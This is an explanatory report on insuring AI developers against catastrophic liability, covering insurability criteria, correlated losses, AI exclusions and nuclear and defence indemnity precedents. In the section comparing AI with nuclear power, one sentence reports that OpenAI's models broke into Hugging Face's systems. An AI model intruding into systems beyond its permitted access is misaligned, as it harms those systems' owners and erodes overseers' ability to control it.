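A developer that couldn't pay for a disaster could in principle insure against one. The insurer would then pay the victims and have a reason to check how well the developer tests its AI. In practice, insurers seem to offer the leading developers at most a few hundred million dollars of cover, and many are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. They fear losses that are large, hard to predict and likely to hit many customers at once. Whether insurance makes customers more careful depends mainly on whether the insurer can see their precautions and charge accordingly.

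### Nine tests of an insurable risk

Insurers often judge a new kind of risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published in 1982. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied them to generative AI. The three criteria in bold are the ones it thought generative AI fails under traditional insurance models.

| Criterion | What insurers need | Concern about generative AI |
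|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Nobody can tell how random the failures are without validating the systems |
| **Maximum possible loss** | A worst case that insurers can afford | Faulty code could disrupt services on a massive scale |
| **Average loss** | Typical claims of moderate size | Misinformation and fines could make typical claims large |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar claims to estimate the odds | Past data are scarce, though claims should become frequent enough |
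| **Information** | Insurers who know nearly as much as their customers | Insurers struggle to check a customer's AI and safeguards |
| Premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises prices, which may exclude small businesses |
| Coverage limits | Limits high enough to satisfy customers | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that fits society's values | Cover for harmful or biased content may be unacceptable |
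| Law | Clear rules that permit the cover | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), the Geneva Association's own summary, names the same three failures. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives two versions of the list. Its detailed discussion matches the summary, but its key judgments wrongly replace average loss with loss frequency. The Geneva Association calls its scoring inherently subjective, so the three failures are the opinion of informed people in the industry, not a measurement.

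CSIS argues that AI has no stable average loss, citing an award of 812 Canadian dollars over Air Canada's chatbot, a $25 million fraud that used faked video of executives, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These are different kinds of event, so an insurer could price chatbot mistakes separately from copyright claims against developers, much as it prices burst pipes separately from earthquakes.

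The lack of information is harder to overcome, because it produces both moral hazard and *adverse selection*, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. Suppose half of an insurer's customers supervise their AI well and expect to lose $10,000 a year, while the other half expect to lose $30,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge each customer $20,000 to break even. If the careful customers won't pay more than $15,000, they leave, and the premium rises to $30,000 for those who remain.

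The Geneva Association found a hint of this in its survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies. Those whose companies had suffered severe AI failures wanted cover more than the others did. Insurers know little about either group. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and reported that most answers were based on opinion because insurers collect so little data on how customers use AI.

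### How one shared fault defeats pooling

An insurer can promise to pay out far more than it holds because its customers rarely all suffer losses in the same year. Suppose it covers 10,000 companies that use AI, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays close to the average of $100 million every year. If the companies all run the same model and one fault hits them all, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer owes nothing in most years and has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion.

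| | Each company has its own faults | One fault hits every company |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $100m | $100m |
| Claims in a typical year | $80m to $120m | Nothing |
| Claims in a bad year | Above $140m less than once in 10,000 years | $10bn about once in 100 years |
| Money the insurer must have ready | $140m | $10bn |
| Premium per company | About $10,200 | About $57,000 |

The premiums are calculated to cover average claims, plus a 5% annual return on any reserve money that the premiums don't supply. Investors want that return because a single bad year could wipe out their money. Few companies would pay $57,000 to cover an average loss of $10,000.

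More customers make separate faults easier to insure. Growing from 10,000 to 40,000 customers cuts the usual swing in claims from about 10% of the average to 5%. But if the customers share a fault, that growth only raises the worst bill, from $10 billion to $40 billion. Even if the insurer spread 10,000 customers evenly across five developers' models, it would face a bill of at least $2 billion about one year in 20.

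According to CSIS, Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker, told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford an AI provider's mistake that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses". In the CrowdStrike outage, one provider's mistake caused many losses in this way. CSIS compares the risk to terrorism, pandemics and nuclear accidents, for which governments have had to support private insurers.

### What businesses can buy

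Most businesses' existing policies don't mention AI, but CSIS reports general agreement that they cover it. This coverage may soon narrow. More than 60 US insurers asked state regulators in 2026 for permission to exclude AI, and by April the regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. In 2025, Verisk, whose subsidiary writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced wordings that exclude generative AI. The wording for general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property, took effect on 1 January 2026.

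Some insurers with approval to exclude AI may not do so. AIG obtained that option but says it has no current plans to use it. W.R. Berkley has proposed a broad clause that would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an insurer could refuse a claim merely because the person suing blamed AI.

CSIS also relies on a grid that compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight kinds of policy and shows 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count exaggerates the gap in coverage. An employment policy isn't meant to pay for a product recall, so most combinations would be uncovered for any risk. Aon published the original version in 2023, before the recent exclusions, so the grid can't measure them.

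Specialist insurers, by contrast, are offering cover for AI. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and underwriters at Beazley ask customers how they govern their AI. These policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large businesses in the Geneva Association's survey thought they already had cover for generative AI. If they are relying on old policies that don't mention it, some could lose that cover at their next renewal without noticing.

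The exclusions might make some deployers more careful. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, says that general liability insurers don't yet model or price AI risk. A business that uses AI recklessly therefore pays the same premium as a careful one, and its insurer pays for its accidents. Under an exclusion, the insurer would no longer cover those accidents.

Suppose the operator of the chemical plant has $1 billion of its own and $200 million of liability insurance, and its insurer then excludes AI. The operator would now have to pay for a $50 million leak itself, so it has more reason to supervise the valves. A $20 billion leak would take everything the operator owns with or without the insurance, so its incentive to prevent that disaster is unchanged, but the neighbours would receive $1 billion instead of $1.2 billion. The exclusion would also reduce the value of any indemnity the operator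 had given the developer.

The legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insurability are exaggerated. The history of cyber insurance, which pays for hacking and data breaches, gives that view some support. The first policies, in the late 1990s, were narrow and had very low limits, and insurers broadened them as they gained experience. The Geneva Association expects cover for AI to grow similarly. This comparison is more convincing for everyday mistakes, where claims will accumulate, than for catastrophes. A $20 billion accident would cost 400 times the highest limit that specialist insurers now offer.

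### What the developers themselves have

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though another person familiar with the policy told the newspaper that the figure was much lower, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Even $300 million is only 1.5% of the roughly $20 billion that Trout estimates insurers would cover for one company. What the industry might be able to cover is therefore far more than it has covered for AI.

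OpenAI and Anthropic have explored captives, according to CSIS. A captive is an insurance company that the insured company owns and funds, and Microsoft, Meta and Google have used them for other risks. CSIS describes a captive as a partition of the company's own balance sheet, so it adds to what victims could collect only if it passes some of the risk to outside insurers. The developer keeps its incentive to be careful because the loss stays with the owners, but a captive brings in no outsider with money at stake who might inspect the testing. EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money for claims.

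A federal judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors in July 2026, according to *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (Brittain, 2026). The settlement is the largest test so far of a developer's insurance, and EconoFact says it is unclear how much of it Anthropic had to pay itself. Anthropic could afford the full amount, which is about 1% of the $131 billion it has on hand. But the settlement was five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover, and it arose from a familiar kind of lawsuit rather than an accident.

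Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). One insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the passage would be weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with what brokers say about the market.

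A $300 million policy is too small to change how much the hypothetical developer would spend on testing to prevent a $20 billion accident. A developer with $5 billion would lose everything with or without the policy. A developer rich enough to pay in full would lose $19.7 billion with the policy instead of $20 billion, and would still spend $60 million on testing.

### When insurance makes a developer more careful

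Full cover could greatly change the developer's choice, for better or worse. The table shows what the developer with $5 billion would do if it insured the whole $20 billion, assuming the insurer sets the premium equal to average claims and adds nothing for its own costs.

| | Testing the developer chooses | Developer's total cost | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $20m | $45m | $120m |
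| Full cover, with a premium that tracks testing | $60m | $110m | $110m |
| Full cover, with a flat premium | $0 | $200m | $200m |

If the insurer bases the premium on testing, raising testing from $20 million to $60 million cuts the developer's premium from $100 million to $50 million. The extra $40 million of testing pays for itself, as it would for a developer that could pay the whole $20 billion. In this case, insurance solves the judgment-proof problem by charging the developer for the risk before an accident happens.

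If the premium is flat, the insurer expects the developer not to test its model and charges $200 million, the average claims from an untested model. Society is then worse off than if the developer had no insurance, although accident victims would receive full compensation.

The developer wouldn't buy either policy voluntarily, because going without costs it only $45 million. Most of the premium would pay to protect victims, since the developer can't lose more than its $5 billion. A law would have to make the insurance compulsory, and requiring it before insurers could judge a developer's testing might reduce safety.

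The developer spends the full $60 million on testing only if the premium falls by more than 80 cents for each dollar that testing removes from expected claims. If the premium fell by only 50 cents, the developer would spend $20 million, the same as it does without insurance.

A retention is a poor substitute. With a flat premium, the developer would spend $60 million on testing only if it had to bear more than $16 billion of the loss itself, and it has only $5 billion. Inspection also costs money, and society gains only $10 million when the developer moves from no insurance to the better policy. Inspections that cost more than that would cancel the gain, unless compensating victims has value in itself.

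### Insurers as private regulators

Insurers have improved safety in other industries. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and US states and cities still base much of their fire law on its codes. Car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. Fires and car crashes are frequent, though, so insurers could learn from their claims which precautions worked. Insurers of AI developers would have no such record for a catastrophe.

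Trout weighs moral hazard against the insurer's own efforts to prevent losses. Insurers can set premiums according to each customer's risk, leave customers with part of the loss, monitor them, refuse to insure those who don't follow a safety standard, and deny claims from those who broke the policy's terms. They can also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules. Insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh moral hazard.

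Trout agrees that this doesn't always happen. Critics of insurers as regulators have documented cases in which insurers underpriced coverage to win customers, failed to cooperate with one another, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information that might be used against them in court.

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison for AI insurance, and its record is discouraging. Schwarcz and Wolff use that record in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) to argue that insurers did little to discipline their customers. CSIS similarly says that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. After heavy losses in the 2010s, insurers raised premiums, narrowed their cover and built better risk models, according to Semafor. These steps protect insurers but could leave customers just as easy to hack.

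CSIS also says, in apparent contradiction, that insurers' demands determined companies' cybersecurity practices and that their questionnaires became the standard checklist. Both accounts can be true, because a questionnaire can lead thousands of companies to adopt the same precautions but records only what they say they do. An insurer that relies on questionnaires can't give much credit for precautions it hasn't seen.

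AI could be harder to inspect. An expert at the insurer Tokio Marine writes in the Geneva Association's report that outsiders can often assess a company's cybersecurity from public data, whereas AI failures mostly stay inside the companies that suffer them. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents and government-licensed organisations to verify companies' safeguards. Those measures would give insurers information they lack, though insurers would still learn little about the chance of a catastrophe from a database of everyday failures.

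### One insurer for a few developers

Trout thinks insurance has the most potential to improve safety where other pressures are weakest. Customers already punish a developer for a product that works badly, so insurers can add little there, but they can do more to reduce the risk of catastrophes that harm outsiders. Whether they do so depends on the kind of company, risk and insurer involved, and on how much insurers compete.

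For frontier AI, Trout recommends a single specialist insurer, ideally a *mutual*, which its customers own. A law would require the few leading developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, but not against routine risks. Developers could not meet this requirement with a captive, which insures only its owner. Trout doesn't expect the specialist insurer to form without a law. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, which did not fund the research.

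This design avoids some of the problems of cyber insurance. A sole insurer has no rival to undercut it, and it keeps the full benefit of any safety research it pays for. It could also afford to inspect its customers. Ten percent of a developer's $50 million premium would pay for a $5 million inspection, while 10% of a small company's $10,000 cyber premium would pay for $1,000 of checking, or roughly a questionnaire.

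A mutual with a few members would still be too small to pool the risk. Suppose five developers each release one model a year like the one in the invented example, and each spends $60 million on testing. Their expected claims would total $250 million a year, so premiums at that level would take 80 years to cover one $20 billion accident. Nuclear insurers have faced a similar shortage of customers and pooled their capacity. The mutual would need outside capital, a government backstop or the right to bill its members after an accident.

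Billing the members equally would cost each $4 billion, including the developer that had only $5 billion. They would then have a strong reason to inspect one another, as in Friedman's proposal for shared liability. But a developer that the mutual refused to insure couldn't legally release its models, so its rivals could shut it out. CSIS raises a broader version of this worry about insurers, who are not accountable to voters and don't have to consider any public interest beyond their own losses.

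## Did indemnifying the nuclear industry make reactors less safe?

US law has limited the nuclear power industry's liability for accidents since 1957, and no study appears to have isolated the limit's effect on safety. In theory, the limit weakens an owner's financial reasons to protect people who live near the plant. But an owner also loses its reactor in a meltdown, and a federal regulator can require safety equipment, so liability is only one influence on how carefully the owner runs the plant.

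### How the Price-Anderson Act came about

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear technology to private companies, under federal regulation. Insurers would cover only $60 million per accident, and a bad accident could cost far more. According to a draft report to Congress, power companies and equipment makers told lawmakers that they would probably stay out of the industry unless Congress limited their liability. Hanson (2021) approved the draft in *Response Sheet* while chairing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors.

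The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 was meant to guarantee money for victims and remove the threat of ruinous claims. An operator's insurers would pay the first $60 million, the federal government the next $500 million, and nobody would owe anything above $560 million.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with the industry's own money. After a serious accident at any large reactor, owners would owe up to $5 million for each large reactor they had. When the 80th large reactor was licensed in November 1982, the industry's maximum contribution reached $400 million, which together with $160 million of private insurance equalled the old limit of $560 million. This ended the federal indemnity for large reactors in practice, and the limit has since grown with the industry's contributions.

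Congress raised the charge to $63 million per reactor in 1988 and $95.8 million in 2005, and later increases have followed inflation. In 2024 Congress extended the act to 31 December 2065. That date applies to newly licensed reactors, since reactors already covered stay covered for as long as they operate.

### Who pays after an accident now

The table shows who would pay for damage to the public from an accident at one large reactor, using the figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

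| Part of the damage | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Up to $500 million | Private insurance that the owner must buy for each site |
| The next $15.0 billion | The owners of all 95 participating reactors, in equal shares of up to $158.0 million per reactor |
| The next $0.8 billion | The same owners, through a 5% surcharge of up to $7.9 million per reactor |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress votes for more |

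Congress has committed to review any accident whose damages exceed the limit and to take the action it considers necessary. The act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

The charge on the 95 reactors is a *retrospective premium*, which owners pay only after an accident. Owners pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full $165.9 million for each reactor would take about seven years, and victims might wait that long for some of their compensation. The yearly limit protects owners, since according to the draft report, companies that are small or own several reactors might be unable to pay if the charge rose above $50 million a year.

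A pool of US insurers called American Nuclear Insurers writes all the private cover. In 2025 its average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The $500 million is the most it will pay over the life of the policy, as the pool explains in *Insurance*. Every other US property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents, much as many insurers now propose to exclude AI.

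The act *channels* claims to the operator, so victims can claim from the reactor's licence holder without working out which company was at fault. The same money protects everyone else who might be liable. At Three Mile Island, for example, it covered the companies that designed, maintained and supplied the plant as well as its owners. Channelling simplifies claims, but it also means a supplier whose faulty valve caused a meltdown would not have to pay the public from its own funds. The operator can still insist on better valves, but its own liability is small compared with the harm a meltdown could cause.

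Operators also give up most of their legal defences if the regulator declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which requires both a substantial release of radiation and substantial damage. Victims then have to prove their injury or loss, its value, and that the radiation caused it, but not that anyone was careless, so the rule is close to strict liability. They can sue up to three years after they discover the injury and its cause, no matter how long ago the accident happened. Proving the cause may still be hard, since a cancer that appears twenty years later could have other origins.

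The 1957 arrangement still applies to reactors below 100 megawatts. Their operators don't pay the retrospective premium. They carry at most $74 million of private insurance, and the federal government pays for damage above that, up to a total of $560 million.

### What Three Mile Island cost

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They later settled a class action for economic losses, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The insurers paid about $71 million in all, which the draft report divides into $42 million for claims and $29 million for expenses.

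The Three Mile Island accident had no detectable effect on the health of workers or the public, and private insurance covered all of the public's claims. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what the insurers paid on those claims. Claims from a US nuclear accident have never exceeded the private insurance, so reactor owners have never had to pay the retrospective premium.

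A worse accident could exceed the limit. Reactor owners have estimated that the most extreme accidents would cause $6 billion to $57 billion in economic damage outside their own plants. The draft report puts the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan at more than $200 billion. The Congressional Research Service puts damage to the public at more than $90 billion, based on media reports. Both figures are several times the US limit for one reactor, although Fukushima involved three.

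### What an owner stands to lose

The owner of the reactor that fails pays very little of the public's losses. The table assumes that it owns only that reactor.

| Damage to the public | Private insurers pay | Owner of the failed reactor pays | Owners of the other 94 reactors pay | Left for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $71 million | $71 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $47 million | $4.5 billion | $0 |
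| $50 billion | $500 million | $166 million | $15.6 billion | $33.7 billion |

Between $500 million and $16.3 billion, the owner pays about one cent of each extra dollar of damage, and above that it pays nothing more. Equal sharing is much of the reason the owner pays so little. If Congress abolished the limit but kept the equal shares, the owner would still pay only $521 million after a $50 billion accident. Under Friedman's proposal for AI developers, by contrast, the company that caused the disaster would pay everything it had before its rivals paid anything.

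An owner has a much stronger reason to protect the reactor itself, because it earns money only while it runs. Lochbaum (2014) argues in *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)* that this difference explains what owners buy. Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer, worked on the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania soon after its owner spent about $100 million on a fifth emergency generator that the regulator did not require. Reactors must shut down if a broken emergency generator isn't repaired within days, so the owner could recover the cost through fewer shutdowns.

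After Fukushima, the regulator's staff recommended filters that would catch radioactive material when operators release pressure from a damaged reactor building. The filters would have cost about $15 million per reactor. Owners spent many millions on portable pumps and generators that help prevent a meltdown but, according to Lochbaum, nothing on filters, which help only after a meltdown, when the reactor is already lost.

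An invented example shows how much of this is due to the limit. A reactor is worth $4 billion to its owner, which has another $10 billion in assets. The reactor has a 0.1% chance of a meltdown during its remaining life, and a meltdown would do $50 billion of harm outside the plant. Adding a generator would halve the chance of a meltdown, and adding a filter would halve the harm outside the plant.

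| | Value of the generator | Value of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| To society | $27 million | $25 million |
| To the owner, under the Price-Anderson Act | $2.1 million | $0 |
| To the owner, with unlimited liability and no insurance | $7 million | $0 |

The table values each device on its own. Once the generator has halved the chance of a meltdown, the filter is worth only $12.5 million to society, and once the filter is in place, the generator is worth only $14.5 million. If each device costs $10 million, both are still worth buying for society, but the owner has too little reason to buy either. Unlimited liability would more than triple the generator's value to the owner. It would not raise the filter's value to the owner, because the $25 billion of harm remaining with the filter in place would bankrupt the company anyway. Because of this judgment-proof problem, abolishing the limit would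 do less for safety in the worst accidents than the limit's critics might hope.

Insurers have no reason to offer a discount for the filter either, since they would pay $500 million whether the harm was $50 billion or $25 billion. Even a 20% discount on a $1.1 million premium would take 68 years to cover the filter's $15 million cost. Lochbaum wants Congress to change the law so that filters lower premiums enough to pay for themselves within a few years. A regulator could also require filters.

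### How large is the subsidy?

Economists have tried to measure how much the liability limit saves reactor owners by estimating what insurance above it would cost. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1990), Dubin and Rothwell fitted a curve relating the size of accidents to their probability, and used it to calculate the average loss above the limit. They based the curve on premiums for the first $160 million of cover, which reflect how much insurers expect to pay for smaller accidents, and on the regulator's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They estimated the subsidy at $60 million a year for each reactor before 1982, and $22 million after Congress raised the limit in 1988.

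Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) argued that the calculation contained a mistake, in a comment that shares the title of Dubin and Rothwell's paper, *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that insurers paid only for accidents with total damage below $160 million, but insurers pay the first $160 million of damage from any accident, however large. The same premium therefore implies that accidents are less likely than they had estimated, and Heyes and Liston-Heyes concluded that the original estimates were four to ten times too high.

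Heyes and Liston-Heyes report in *Capping Environmental Liability* that the corrected subsidy was $13.3 million per reactor per year before the 1988 change and $2.3 million after it. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the subsidy for such a reactor was about 0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour before the change and 0.03 cents after it.

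These estimates depend heavily on the chance of a disaster, which nobody knows well. A $200 billion accident would leave about $184 billion above today's limit. If the chance of such an accident were one in a million per reactor per year, the average uncovered loss would be $184,000 per reactor per year. At one in 100,000, it would be $1.8 million. Experts disagree by about that much. Heyes and Liston-Heyes cite estimates from 0.85 to 11 in a million for the worst kind of accident at Canadian reactors. Insurers also seem to have been more pessimistic than the regulator. Dubin and Rothwell (1987) calculated in an earlier paper, *Preparing for the Improbable*, that premiums implied a chance of a serious accident at least thirty times the regulator's estimate, unless the insurance was extremely expensive to administer.

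The subsidy also shows only how much expected harm the owner can ignore, not which precautions the owner skips as a result or how much safety is lost. If the subsidy is $2.3 million a year, a precaution that cut the risk of the largest accidents by a tenth would be worth $230,000 a year to outsiders, but the owner would have no reason to count that benefit. The subsidy doesn't show whether any such precaution was available at that price.

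The limit can also affect total risk by encouraging companies to build more reactors. Heyes and Liston-Heyes cite an executive at New Brunswick Power, a Canadian utility, who said in 1994 that the company would not have built its reactor without Canada's liability limit of 75 million Canadian dollars. They calculate that the limit protected the owners of Ontario's reactors from paying for at least 80% of the damage they could expect to cause outside their plants. But that expected damage was typically less than one Canadian cent per kilowatt-hour, compared with 3.5 cents of environmental harm from coal plants with pollution controls and 1.4 cents from gas. If reactors built under the limit replaced coal plants, the limit could have reduced total harm even if it made each reactor slightly more dangerous.

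### Would a larger charge speed up safety work?

Dubin and Rothwell's 1987 paper addresses safety most directly, although it is a simulation. After Three Mile Island, the regulator told owners to install computer displays for control rooms, better emergency procedures and emergency response centres, but set no common deadline. The cost was likely to fall as more plants installed the systems, so waiting saved money but left the reactor more exposed to an accident.

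The simulation assumed that the systems cost the first owners $17 million and cut the annual chance of an accident from 0.03% to 0.027%. It then calculated how long an average owner would wait to install them under different retrospective premiums. In some versions every owner paid the same amount after an accident, while in others owners that had installed the systems got a discount of up to 30%.

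| Maximum charge per reactor | Wait if everyone pays the same | Wait with a 30% discount for installing |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million (the rule at the time) | 3.81 years | 3.64 years |
| $65 million | 3.58 years | 1.65 years |
| $105 million | 3.43 years | 0.54 years |

Raising an equal charge from $5 million to $65 million leads an owner to install the new systems only about twelve weeks sooner. The systems reduce the owner's own risk of an accident by 0.003 percentage points a year, which lowers its expected charge by about $2,000 a year. With a discount for installing the systems, the owner also saves money whenever any other reactor in the country has a serious accident, so it installs them more than two years sooner.

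Congress raised the charge but kept the shares equal. Today's charge is worth roughly $60 million in 1987 money, close to the middle row of the table. If the simulation is right, the increase since 1987 has done little for safety, and a discount for safer plants would have done much more.

The results depend on the model's assumptions, including that owners cannot pass the charge on to their customers. State regulators could weaken the incentive by letting them do so. Dubin and Rothwell did have some empirical evidence that owners respond to risk, since plants with more equipment failures and operating errors installed the control-room displays sooner. But that finding concerns the chance of an accident, not the limit on liability.

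### Inspections by insurers and by the industry itself

In the 1980s American Nuclear Insurers supplemented the equal charge by adjusting each plant's premium according to radiation exposure, its record with the regulator, significant events and the integrity of the reactor building. The adjustment ranged from a 20% discount for a safe plant to a 30% surcharge for one with a poor rating. On the average premium of $800,000, the difference between the two was $400,000 a year. That is small compared with the roughly $100 million a year that Dubin and Rothwell expected an owner to lose on replacement power after an accident.

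The inspections may therefore matter more than the prices. According to Trout, the insurers' specialist engineers inspect plants regularly and send the owners their reports and recommendations. The pool has no competitors for this insurance, so an owner that dislikes the advice can't switch to a more lenient insurer.

After Three Mile Island, power companies also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants and shares good practice among them. Once, when a company had ignored warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

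Insurance gives INPO much of its power. The regulator requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited currently provides it. This is a mutual owned by the power companies, and its members must belong to INPO. An owner that left INPO would risk losing the insurance it needs to operate.

Owners also have reasons to want their rivals inspected, since a disaster at one plant could cost each of the others $165.9 million per reactor and turn the public and regulators against all of them. Trout reports that researchers have found INPO very effective, but gives no figures for how much it reduced accidents or failures.

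### Why the effect of the limit is so hard to isolate

To measure the effect, a researcher would need to compare similar reactors with different liability limits. But the act has covered every US commercial reactor, and changes to the limit applied to all the large ones together. Three Mile Island led to new equipment requirements, compulsory clean-up insurance and INPO within a few years, just as the retrospective premium was replacing the government's indemnity. If reactors became safer in the 1980s, any of these changes could be responsible.

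Counting accidents wouldn't settle the question either. If 95 reactors ran for 40 years, each with a one in 10,000 chance per year of a serious accident, there would be a 68% chance of seeing none. If the liability limit had doubled the risk, that chance would still be 47%, so a record with no serious accidents would be consistent with both cases.

Researchers can study smaller events instead. Some US reactors sell electricity at market prices, while others sell at prices that regulators set to cover their costs. An article published by LSE (2014) concludes that the move to market prices increased production without making plants less safe. Its explanation is that a company selling at market prices loses more income when a safety problem shuts its reactor. This is evidence that the prospect of losing income can encourage owners to operate carefully, but it doesn't show how they respond to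 harm that other people would bear.

### The Department of Energy's contractors

The act protects the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities more completely than it protects power companies. Their liability for an accident in the United States is limited to $16.6 billion, and the department can promise to pay all of it. The contractors don't pay a retrospective premium, so taxpayers would bear the cost. Other contractors may receive similar promises under Public Law 85-804, which is used mainly in defence.

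The contractors argue that they couldn't work without this protection because the potential claims are too large for most of them to risk (Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group, 2021). The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) recommended keeping the indemnity for work in the United States "unchanged and undiminished". Both have an interest in keeping the indemnity, since the contractors receive the protection and the department needs companies to run its sites.

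The indemnity creates a more serious moral hazard for a contractor running a government-owned facility than for a power company, which loses its own reactor if it causes a meltdown. The contractor may lose its contract and reputation, but the government loses the facility and pays the victims.

Congress added civil penalties for contractors in 1988 to restore some of the missing incentive. The department can fine a contractor that breaks its nuclear safety rules, and employees and directors can face criminal penalties for knowing and wilful violations. A fine doesn't depend on an accident, so it can discourage a dangerous practice that would probably never cause one. Fines work only if inspectors find violations and, like Weil's punitive damages, they have to be larger if many violations go unpunished.

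The 1988 law exempted some non-profit contractors. Congress later narrowed the exemption, and the department can now fine non-profit contractors up to the management fees they receive under the contract. A non-profit with a fee of $5 million would reach that limit with its second $4 million fine and could not be fined for further violations. The argument for the limit is that such organisations may have little other money. They may also care more about their research reputation than about the fee, but that would encourage careful work with or without fines.

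### How far the comparison with AI goes

Trout recommends nuclear insurance as a precedent for AI because nuclear power and advanced AI both involve rare disasters that insurers have little data to price. But the nuclear scheme depends on several conditions that AI doesn't meet.

The nuclear regulator knows where every reactor is. The United States has 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), and an owner can't run one without a licence and proof of insurance. The regulator can also require safety equipment that liability gives owners too little reason to buy, such as the control-room displays. No US agency licenses AI models in this way. One model can serve thousands of businesses, and if its developer publishes it for download, nobody can list all the places where it runs. If Congress limited AI developers' liability without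 giving a regulator similar powers, nothing would require developers to take precautions that liability gave them too little reason to take.

A reactor owner's strongest private incentive to prevent a meltdown is that it would destroy the reactor. This incentive is also weaker for AI developers, who can usually correct a model after an accident and keep selling it. OpenAI still had its models after those models broke into Hugging Face's systems. A developer could lose customers, but that depends on how they react, while a melted reactor earns nothing regardless of public opinion.

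Channelling, which sends every claim to one company, is also harder to apply to AI. A nuclear operator controls its reactor, so making it liable gives an incentive to the company that, apart from its suppliers, can do most to reduce the risk. With AI, the developer and the deployer can both prevent accidents, so channelling liability to one would leave the other with too little reason to take care.

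The money would come from fewer companies, so one developer's bankruptcy would leave a much larger shortfall in the fund. Raising $15 billion takes $158 million from each of 95 reactors, but would take $3 billion from each of five frontier developers.

A law limiting AI liability would also have to define a single incident. The nuclear limit applies to each incident, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that releases from three reactors at one site would raise it to $47.8 billion. If a faulty AI model damaged 10,000 businesses on the same day, a court could count one incident and apply one limit, or count 10,000 incidents and apply a separate limit to each, which would leave total liability effectively unlimited.

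Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, classifies nuclear accidents as low-complexity risks with long-lasting effects. AI can cause harms ranging from false statements about one person to attacks on infrastructure, and the developer, deployer and victim may be in different countries. Countries have at least agreed on a nuclear compensation treaty, which could add up to about $57 million after a US accident. Tran also questions whether governments should use public money to cover private risks from technologies that, unlike vaccines and renewable energy, do not clearly provide a public good.

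The nuclear industry may come to depend less on a few large sites. In April 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a faster way to license very small reactors in large numbers (*NRC Proposes a New Licensing Framework to Accelerate Safe, High-Volume Deployment*, 2026). Under the current rules, reactors that small would pay nothing towards an accident elsewhere, and the government would indemnify them as it did the first power plants in 1957.

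## How does the US government indemnify defence contractors, and with what effect?

The US government protects defence contractors from the cost of accidents in several ways. Under Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, the head of an agency can promise to pay for accidents caused by unusually dangerous work. Another statute lets the Army, Navy and Air Force make similar promises in research contracts. Courts have also created the government contractor defence, which blocks some lawsuits over equipment built to a design the government approved. Nuclear weapons contractors rely mainly on the Price-Anderson indemnity.

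| | Public Law 85-804 | Research indemnity | Government contractor defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | The government pays the claim | The government pays the claim | The court rejects the claim |
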